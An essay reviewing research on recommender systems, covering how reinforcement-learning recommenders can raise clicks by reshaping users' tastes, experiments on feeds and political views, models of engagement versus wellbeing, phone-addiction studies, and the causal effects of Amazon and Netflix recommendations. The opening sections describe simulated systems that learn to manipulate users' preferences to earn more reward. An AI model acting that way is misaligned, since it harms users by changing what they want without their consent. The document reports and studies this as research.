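Researchers have worried for some years that a recommender system could get better results by changing people's tastes. This applies especially to reinforcement learning, a method for pursuing delayed results such as return visits. Here, the state is the system's record of a user, such as her recent clicks, an action is a recommendation, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

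Suppose a user clicks on 40% of cooking videos and 20% of poker videos, and that seeing one poker video raises her chance of clicking on the next one to 70%. The system has two recommendations to make:

| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Cooking | Poker | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Poker | Cooking | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Poker | Poker | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 |

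A system that maximises only the next click recommends cooking both times. One that maximises total clicks shows her poker, accepting a lower chance of a click now in return for more clicks later. If later clicks count for less, poker is still the better choice as long as the second click is worth more than two-thirds as much as the first. Over ten recommendations the gap would be much wider, with 6.5 expected clicks for poker and 4 for cooking.

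Turning her into a poker fan raises the system's score, although nobody gave it that goal. The reward doesn't account for whether she would have wanted her new taste. The change may not be bad for her, but the system has the same incentive to produce it either way.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least some situation, it has learned to make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. To show that click records don't settle what a user prefers, they describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but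 an article about national politics would suit only Alice.

They then ran a simulation with five artificial users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed, based on some research into social media, that seeing the other side's content makes partisans like their own side's content more. The system exploited this effect with every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked and much of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles they rarely clicked on. It could then get more clicks than before by showing them left-wing articles.

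Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed why a recommender system trained to look no further than the next click might not be safe. If engineers judge the system by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call the second incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, for example because its training ignores the later effects of its recommendations. But adding a second layer of selection on top of that training can lead the system to act on it.

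The researchers simulated a news site and trained 20 copies of a short-sighted system in parallel, regularly replacing the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Copies that happened to make their users more predictable tended to survive. With this selection, accuracy improved faster, and the simulated users' interests drifted faster and further, than without it. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, and selection increased it. They also tried moving the copies between different sets of users, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

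Companies make a similar selection when they test versions of a ranking and keep the ones with better retention. Each version may predict only immediate responses, but the company chooses among them by results that take weeks to appear. A version that made people's tastes more predictable would have an advantage, and the engineers who picked it might never know why it did better. Whether this has happened on a real platform is an open question.

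In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues looked for a way to predict changes in users' tastes before a company launches a new recommender system. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to estimate how tastes would develop under different systems. Their baseline was a feed of random items, which they treated as a rough stand-in for having no recommender system. They tested the method on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up.

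| Simulated system | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. The short-sighted system moved people's tastes in the same direction, but less far. When Carroll and colleagues penalised the long-horizon system for moving tastes away from the two baselines, it largely stopped doing so. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, though they describe the loss as slight. No company is likely to give up that much voluntarily when Netflix considers improvements of a fraction of 1% worth having.

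Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on the incentive. Their simulated users drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and their choices are more predictable with some tastes than with others. All three simulations show that a system can find this strategy if people's tastes respond to recommendations as the simulations assume, but none measures whether real people's tastes do. The random feed is also a debatable baseline, since a year of random videos would presumably change a person's tastes too.

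### Learned tastes and created tastes

As with the milk frother, the records on real people look the same whether a feed has found a taste or created one. Suppose a woman plays 5% of the chess videos in her feed in January and 25% in March. The system might have learned that she prefers short puzzles to long lectures, and so chosen better videos for the same taste. A run of chess videos might also have made her care about chess. Or she may have become interested for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as meeting someone at a chess club.

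Randomly assigning people to different feeds would rule out outside influences such as the chess club. Researchers would also need to measure people's tastes outside the feed to tell whether the feed had changed those tastes or had only become better at matching them. Studies of consumer tastes rarely do both. Political scientists regularly ask people about their opinions outside the feed, so the best evidence on whether feeds change people's minds comes from politics.

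For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube, controlled its recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch an opening video. They then chose each following video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The fourth experiment gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

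The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had no detectable polarising effect on political attitudes. The opening video did affect the views of moderates, so the surveys could detect some changes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the slanted version differed from the balanced one by one recommendation in four. The result is evidence against a rapid effect on most viewers but, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, it does not rule out a slow effect or a strong effect on a few people.

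Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

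Turning on the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political views to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who didn't switch. Across all the questions on policy and current affairs, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

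Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among people who already used it, 40 to 41% had a negative view of Zelensky whether or not they turned it off, about the same as among those who had just turned it on. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts would then keep appearing in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

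This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. However, nobody in the X experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the persistence is partly inferred from comparing two groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have a college degree. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

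### From opinions to tastes

Some of this probably carries over to what people watch and buy. On X, users' views on current issues shifted but their party loyalty didn't, which suggests that loosely held attitudes are easier to change. Most people's views on products such as milk frothers are very loosely held, so they may also be easy to change. The effect could last in the same way for shopping, because someone who follows a brand or creator during a week of enthusiasm will keep seeing their posts after it fades.

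The X experiment included one measure close to a consumer taste, which was whether people followed more entertainment accounts. The algorithmic feed contained about a fifth more posts from these accounts than the chronological one, but seven weeks of it did not lead people to follow more of them. The extra exposure apparently did not give people a lasting taste for entertainment, at least as measured by follows.

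People also test their purchases by using them, while their political opinions mostly go untested. A woman who buys a milk frother because of her feed will know within a week whether she likes frothy coffee, but an American whose feed changes his mind about Zelensky may never see anything that changes it back. This should limit how far a feed can lead people towards products they end up disliking, though it protects them less from products they enjoy but would have been happy without.

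The YouTube-style experiments may be the most relevant to a video platform. Participants watched different videos for different lengths of time, but their political opinions did not detectably change. A company that sells advertising by the minute can benefit from changes in viewing time even if viewers' opinions stay the same.

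## When time spent differs from what people want

If people watch for longer after a change to their feed, the videos may have got better, or people may be watching past the point where they would rather have stopped. A record of viewing time looks much the same either way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a platform run only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, can still make them worse off if it measures their happiness by how long they stay.

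### Two selves, one feed

The model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self considers the whole session and what else the user could be doing. It decides whether to open the app, but once the user is watching, it decides whether to continue only when a video doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, although some of the guests who ate the crisps were hoping the host would take the bowl away.

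Three numbers describe the feed. The first, *v*, is the average value of a video to the reflective self while she still wants to watch, compared with a value *W* for spending the same time on something else. The second, *q*, is the chance after each video that she still wants more. The third, *p*, is the chance that a video sets off the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". On average, she then watches

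1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

videos. The first term is the number she wants, and the second is the number she watches after she has had enough. Those extra videos are worth nothing to her and each costs her *W*, so the net value of the session is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5. She wants ten videos and watches eleven. She gains 0.5 on each of the ten and loses 1 on the extra one, for a net value of 4. The company then tests two changes. One adds autoplay, which raises *p* to 0.75. The other improves the videos so that she wants twelve.

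| Version | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| With autoplay | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| With better videos | 12 | 1 | 13 | 5 |

An A/B test that measured session length would show the same 18% gain from autoplay and from the better videos. But autoplay halves the session's value to the user, while the better videos raise it by a quarter.

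If the company kept raising *p*, her sessions would lengthen until she was watching fifteen videos, five of them unwanted, for a net value of zero. Beyond that point, she would expect opening the app to leave her worse off and would quit. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

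Moreish videos can sometimes be good for her. If a livelier presenter raised *p* to 0.75 and *v* to 1.8, the net value would be 10 × 0.8 − 3 = 5, which is better than the original. Long, poor sessions can also have causes other than impulse. A man who wants to fix a tap may sit through a series of instructional videos when one short one would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally worthwhile. A feed that mixes physics lectures with celebrity gossip probably fails both conditions.

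### Data that could reveal the difference

A company could ask people how much they had wanted to watch. In the example, the gap between wanted and actual viewing would be three videos for the autoplay version and one for the better-videos version. But closing that gap would be a poor goal in itself, because it would be zero if nobody used the app, and the livelier presenter widened it while leaving the viewer better off.

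Counting how many users come back also helps. Suppose another user has something better to do, so his *W* is 1.2. The original feed is worth 1.8 to him and the autoplay version −0.6, so he leaves. Average session length among the remaining users would still rise, but a company that also counted users would see the loss.

Break prompts also provide evidence. Someone who still wants to watch will dismiss the prompt, while someone watching on impulse may take the chance to leave, so if many people leave after each prompt, that suggests a moreish feed. This only works if the prompt interrupts people. The clips in the sleep-reminder experiment probably didn't, because they were short videos themselves.

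Platforms run satisfaction surveys, but they get far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the surveys to learn when engagement is a reliable measure of what people want. For example, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the feed is probably both valuable and hard to stop using, and the company might help people stop sooner.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

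Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that recommender systems are biased towards the impulsive self because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. This is plausible, but Lerman offers a framework without new measurements. The best-known test of the idea is Milli, Carroll and colleagues' (2023) audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

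In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and rated what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

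| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

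Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, although people sometimes cite the audit as proof that users dislike what the algorithm picks. They wanted fewer like them only when the tweets were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, but a preference of 0.06 standard deviations is very weak evidence that they stayed because they liked the tweets much better. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, since a company that tests for retention should avoid upsetting people, but readers reported feeling both happier and angrier.

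The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

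This side effect may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

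Milli and colleagues published the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, but it describes the algorithm Twitter used in February 2023, before the company became X and rebuilt its ranking around a transformer. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The later seven-week experiment on X detected no change in hostility towards the other party, so a tweet can apparently make someone think worse of the other side for a moment without having a lasting effect.

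A browser-extension study described in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) estimated how toxic content affects both engagement and users' welfare. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users and very frequent posters. The redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, which suggests that hostility is not what people enjoy about their feeds.

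### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated how much time people would rather not have spent on their phones, which ratings of individual posts don't show. The experiment involved about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. It focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

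To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also made people want them less, so in the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and for 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

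Participants predicted fairly accurately that the reduction would outlast the payments. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and someone planning around a habit would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. The researchers calculate that fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. The actual reduction was about two minutes a day and may have been zero.

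To measure self-control, the researchers let a separate random group set daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most participants could not immediately override a limit they had reached. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones tight enough to matter and were still using them in the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is hard to explain if they were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted, since people with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for limits.

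About half of the time saved on the limited apps went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by much less than 22 minutes. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps.

### How 22 minutes became 31%

Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. That is about twice the measured effect of the limits, and the difference comes from their model of habit.

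In the model, people choose as if each hour on the apps were worth a little more than they would have judged in advance. This temptation increases their use now, which strengthens their habit later. The researchers assume that the limits removed temptation completely, so they take its direct effect to be the reduction of 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks after people got the limits.

The paid group provides the strength of the habit. A reduction of 56 minutes was followed by one of 19, so each minute of use in one three-week period leads to about 19/56 = 0.34 minutes in the next. The effect then shrinks by about 70% each period, and the total is

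0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … ≈ 0.49.

Each minute of use that temptation adds therefore leads to about half a minute of habitual use, which strengthens the habit further, and so on. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 times the initial one. Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153 minutes.

Unlike the 16%, which was measured, the 31% is a projection. If the multiplier were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. However, most of their alternative assumptions produce a figure above 31%, and so does reweighting the participants to resemble the American population.

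Participants also varied widely around the average. In a later discussion of the experiment in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, that the participants were all adults, and that the surveys walked people through setting their limits. Putting the same feature in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

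The control group underestimated its future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded people of their recent use. In the two-selves model, the reflective self knows exactly how much time a visit will take and quits the app as soon as it stops being worth it. But someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep coming back for some time after that point.

### Staying because everyone else does

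A person with perfect self-control can still spend time on an app that she wishes did not exist. If all her friends arrange their evenings on Instagram, she may be better off joining them than missing out, and better off still if none of them used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

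The researchers first asked users of each app how much money they would need to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that some of them might receive real offers based on what they said. They then asked about a deactivation covering all participating students at the same university, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up. Students could ask to be paid for taking part or offer to pay for the deactivation.

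| Average value to current users of four weeks of the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone else stays on it | $55 | $47 |
| If other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average student on TikTok wanted $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $24 for the whole campus to quit together. Compared with a campus without TikTok, that student is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and $79 worse off ($24 + $55) as the only one without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each student does better by staying although the average student would be better off if they all quit. By their measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone had quit.

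The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether the students disliked technology companies in general or enjoyed the thought of other people putting down their phones. People value map apps mostly for their own use, and the experiment found that the apps' existence had a large positive value. Doubt that the mass deactivation would happen probably didn't create the original result. On average, students put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence.

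The answers to a simpler question don't match the dollar figures well. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while 60% put a negative value on it in the experiment. Students may find four weeks off TikTok with their friends more appealing than abolishing it. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, a higher share than put a negative value on it in the experiment. The trap seems real for many students, but its estimated size depends a good deal on how researchers ask, and students on a campus are probably more exposed to it than most people.

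When the researchers asked users who wanted the apps gone why they still used them, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Time limits do little for these users, because each would be worse off leaving while the others stayed. Retention is also a poor measure of their satisfaction, because they will keep coming back for as long as their friends do.

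### Autoplay, endless feeds and unpredictable rewards

Critics often blame excessive use on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which remove a moment when a person would otherwise decide whether to continue. In the two-selves model, these features raise *p* by giving the reflective self fewer chances to step in. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this effect of autoplay from their assumptions and do not test it on real viewers.

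Their model also suggests that turning autoplay off may help less than hoped. Having to choose the next video gives a viewer a pause, but the screen usually fills with thumbnails, any of which might tempt her. If each thumbnail independently has a 30% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is 76% with four thumbnails (1 − 0.7⁴) and 97% with ten. More thumbnails also make it likelier that she finds something she really wants, so the best number for her is hard to work out, and an A/B test on viewing time would tend to pick too many.

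Unpredictable reward, familiar from slot machines, is a different mechanism. Animals trained to press a lever for food keep pressing for longer after the food stops if it used to arrive unpredictably. Similarly, a person may keep scrolling through dull posts because the next one might be wonderful. The analogy is imperfect because casinos set the odds of their machines deliberately, whereas recommender systems are designed to make every item appeal to the user, and the dull posts are mostly mistakes. Researchers could test the idea by showing two groups the same videos, with the good ones evenly spaced for one group and randomly scattered for the other, and comparing how long each group watched.

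The experiment by Allcott and colleagues can't show how much each of these features matters, because it limited or discouraged the use of whole apps. The 48 minutes a day could come from autoplay, notifications, the videos themselves or a habit of reaching for the phone in queues. However, the limits varied in strictness. Some people could extend a limit as soon as they reached it, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. The researchers are using this variation to study whether a short delay is enough for temptation to pass.

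One useful proposed definition is that a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, yet use it when it is there. A feature they would choose to keep is merely engaging. Both kinds can raise viewing time, so if people watched less when an experiment removed autoplay, that would not show whether autoplay was addictive or engaging. Researchers would also have to ask people beforehand whether they wanted it on, preferably with some money at stake.

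### The dispute over "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in the economists' sense, meaning a habit combined with a self-control problem. Habit alone doesn't qualify, since a person can form a habit of running and be glad of it. By this definition, they have good evidence that most participants were at least slightly addicted.

Psychiatrists require more than unwanted use to diagnose an addiction. The *DSM-5*, the American manual of mental disorders, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, marked by persistent gambling despite harm and difficulty controlling it. It does not list social media addiction, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. A jury's finding that a company designed an addictive product does not resolve that disagreement, because the jurors were not diagnosing users in general.

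Symptom questionnaires can make addiction look almost universal. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of the milder symptoms on the questionnaire, and 41% had at least one of the more severe ones. But the most common symptom, reported by over 70%, was checking the phone immediately on waking, and many people use their phone as an alarm clock. Other symptoms, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, are much better evidence of a problem.

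People who say they are addicted to an app may mean anything from real distress to being fond of it. The 2025 study of donated TikTok histories combined self-reports with viewing data, but its most addicted group was still hard to identify from viewing patterns. A person may use an app heavily without having any symptoms, or have several symptoms without watching for unusually long.

The choice of word affects what people expect a remedy to do. A time limit may be enough for someone who loses half an hour a day to a habit. Someone who can't stop despite losing sleep or a job may need treatment. A figure such as 31% of average use gives very little information about how many people are in that position.

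### Heavy use that people value

Much heavy use is probably worth it to the users. About 42% of the participants in the 2020 experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Cutting use by almost an hour a day improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although three weeks may be too short to tell.

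The payments also provide evidence that people valued the apps. When offered $2.50 for each hour they gave up, people cut their use by 39% and kept 61%, so they acted as if most of their time on the apps was worth more than $2.50 an hour. Some of that apparent value was temptation, which Allcott and colleagues estimate at about $1.09 an hour. After subtracting this, an hour that someone would barely refuse to sell for $2.50 would still be worth about $1.41 by her own earlier judgement.

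By this estimate, overuse costs each person only about 22 cents a day, because the minutes people regret are mostly worth only slightly less to them than the alternative. The total for American social media users is about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that individual platforms give their American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year. But such estimates generally assume that other people keep using the platform. The students in the trap experiment valued TikTok at $55 under that assumption, but at −$24 when they could all leave together, so the larger figures may overstate how much users benefit.

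Stated preferences have their own biases. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self as the real person, but someone who plans on Sunday to watch only documentaries may be wrong about what will do her good after work on Tuesday. People also like to give respectable answers in surveys. These biases are a bigger concern for the Twitter ratings, which cost nothing to give, than for the time limits, which people paid for and kept using for weeks. About 4% of those offered limits permanently opted out, so a few may have found their plans too strict.

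If the 31% estimate is right, the average participant would have spent about 105 minutes a day on these apps even with perfect self-control.

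## How much recommendations change what people watch and buy

Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon might click on a hat listed beside them and buy it. Amazon will record a sale that came through a recommendation, but the recommendation didn't necessarily cause the sale. A person who needs gloves in November may well need a hat too, and might have searched for one anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, use gloves and hats to illustrate this problem, which they call correlated demand. This problem is hard to avoid because a "Customers who bought this also bought" list consists of products that the same people tend to want.

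People still quote the raw share of sales that come through recommendations. Emory Business' *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit "buy"* (2021) quotes a professor who attributes "a good 35 percent of Amazon sales" to them. Even if 35% of sales do come through recommendations, many of those purchases might have happened without them.

### Sudden surges on Amazon

Sharma and colleagues could not run an A/B test on Amazon, so they looked for a natural experiment, an event that happens to work much like random assignment. They had browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share through a browser toolbar. The records covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of these visits came from clicks on recommendations.

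The natural experiments were sudden surges in visits to one product. When George Saunders promoted his book *Tenth of December* on television, for instance, many people visited its Amazon page, which also listed his earlier books. If the interview had made people curious only about the new book, the recommendations would have caused any extra visits to the earlier ones through that page. But if it had made people curious about Saunders in general, some would have looked up his earlier books anyway. The researchers therefore kept only the surges during which direct visits to the recommended products, through search or browsing, stayed roughly steady. Of the 4,774 surges they found of at least five times the normal traffic, about 90% passed this test.

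Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of them lead to a click on a recommendation. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 extra clicks, or 3% of visits. If recommendations also cause clicks on 3% of visits on an ordinary day, they cause three of the 12 clicks. The other nine probably came from people who were already interested in the recommended product and used the link because it was convenient.

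These invented numbers are close to the real averages. Sharma and colleagues estimate that recommendations caused at most 25% of clicks, and that at least 75% would probably have happened anyway. They call 25% an upper bound because the calculation assumes that no ordinary visitor would have found the recommended product on their own. Shoppers would also search harder if Amazon removed recommendations from the whole site.

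The estimate could also be too low. Requiring steady direct visits tends to select products whose recommendations interest few people, which lowers the measured click rate. The study covered only the "also bought" lists, which were the same for every visitor, and e-books made up an unusually large share of the surges. It measured page views because the records did not reliably identify purchases, and its Amazon data are more than a decade old.

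If the 25% figure applied to all recommendations on the site, they would have caused about 8% of product page views. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with a similar result. For a month in 2012, a Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of its 600,000 participating users and not to others, and the recommendations raised page views per person by 5 to 9%.

### Netflix with worse recommendations

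Netflix traces about 80% of its viewing to recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much viewing the company would lose if its recommendations were worse. The paper uses a structural model, a set of equations for how people choose, which researchers fit to real behaviour and then use to simulate situations nobody has observed. As in the simple Netflix model described earlier, each title has a value to the viewer, and a recommendation adds a bonus. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. Netflix's recommendations vary partly at random because the system explores, which helped the researchers separate the bonus from people's existing tastes.

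They then replaced the current recommendations with three alternatives:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A personalised method from about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day. The concentration measure is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take most of the audience. The older method, matrix factorisation, infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. The researchers used a basic, untuned version, not the one Netflix used to run.

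The 16% and the 80% are compatible. If every subscriber's home page showed random titles, people would still watch on most of the days they do now, including many when their viewing currently begins with a recommendation. They would search for programmes they had heard about, continue series they had started and sometimes find something tolerable among the random titles. But random titles are still recommendations of a sort, so the 16% isn't the loss from having no recommendations at all. It also measures days of viewing, while the 80% measures hours.

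For each title, Zielnicki and colleagues also compared users who get a Netflix recommendation for it with average users who don't. Those who get the recommendation are much more likely to watch. For a typical recommended title, 51.3% of this gap is selection, meaning that Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 6.8% is exposure, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9% is targeting, meaning that the chosen people respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would.

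Suppose one average user in 1,000 would watch a certain thriller today without a recommendation. Exposure alone would roughly triple that, to three. The percentages then imply that, among the people Netflix chooses to recommend it to, about 16 in 1,000 would watch it without the recommendation and about 30 with it. So a little over half of those 30 would have watched it anyway. Many of the other 14 would presumably have watched something else on Netflix, so recommendations can have a large effect on which titles people watch but a much smaller one on whether they watch at all.

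The size of the targeting effect depends partly on the model. The model gives everyone the same bonus for a given title, so the people chosen to see a recommendation respond more only because they were already closer to watching. To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. The model's predictions of which titles would gain or lose viewers had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the home page, but replacing every recommendation with a random title would be a far bigger change. The researchers think their estimates are probably too low, because people would trust the home page less if its suggestions got worse.

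Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. These ties are a reason for some caution because outsiders can't rerun the analysis on Netflix's data, though the results are much less favourable to the recommender system than the 80% figure.

### Two months of improvements

The Netflix holdback test of early 2025 measured a much smaller change, but it assigned subscribers at random. It tested routine improvements, such as retrained models and new weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings. Subscribers who received them watched 0.37% more hours, played something 0.62% more often and tried 1.2% more distinct titles.

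Moderately popular titles gained most. Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by how often people played them and found that the top 5% lost some of their share of both recommendations and plays, mostly to other titles in the top half. The bottom half hardly changed. Recommendations became 5.7% less concentrated and plays 1.2% less. The researchers argue that better software helps moderately popular titles most because the biggest hits already reach nearly everyone who would like them, while the most obscure titles have too few viewers for the system to predict who would like them.

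The extra programmes people watched seem to have been about as good as the rest. People gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but the share of plays that earned one fell slightly. That share may have fallen because people got further down their lists, since the titles they played later in the experiment tended to suit them less well.

The test raised days with a play by 0.21%, while in the structural model the current system is 4% ahead of matrix factorisation. As a rough comparison, Netflix would need a gain like the test's every two months for a little over three years to reach 4%.

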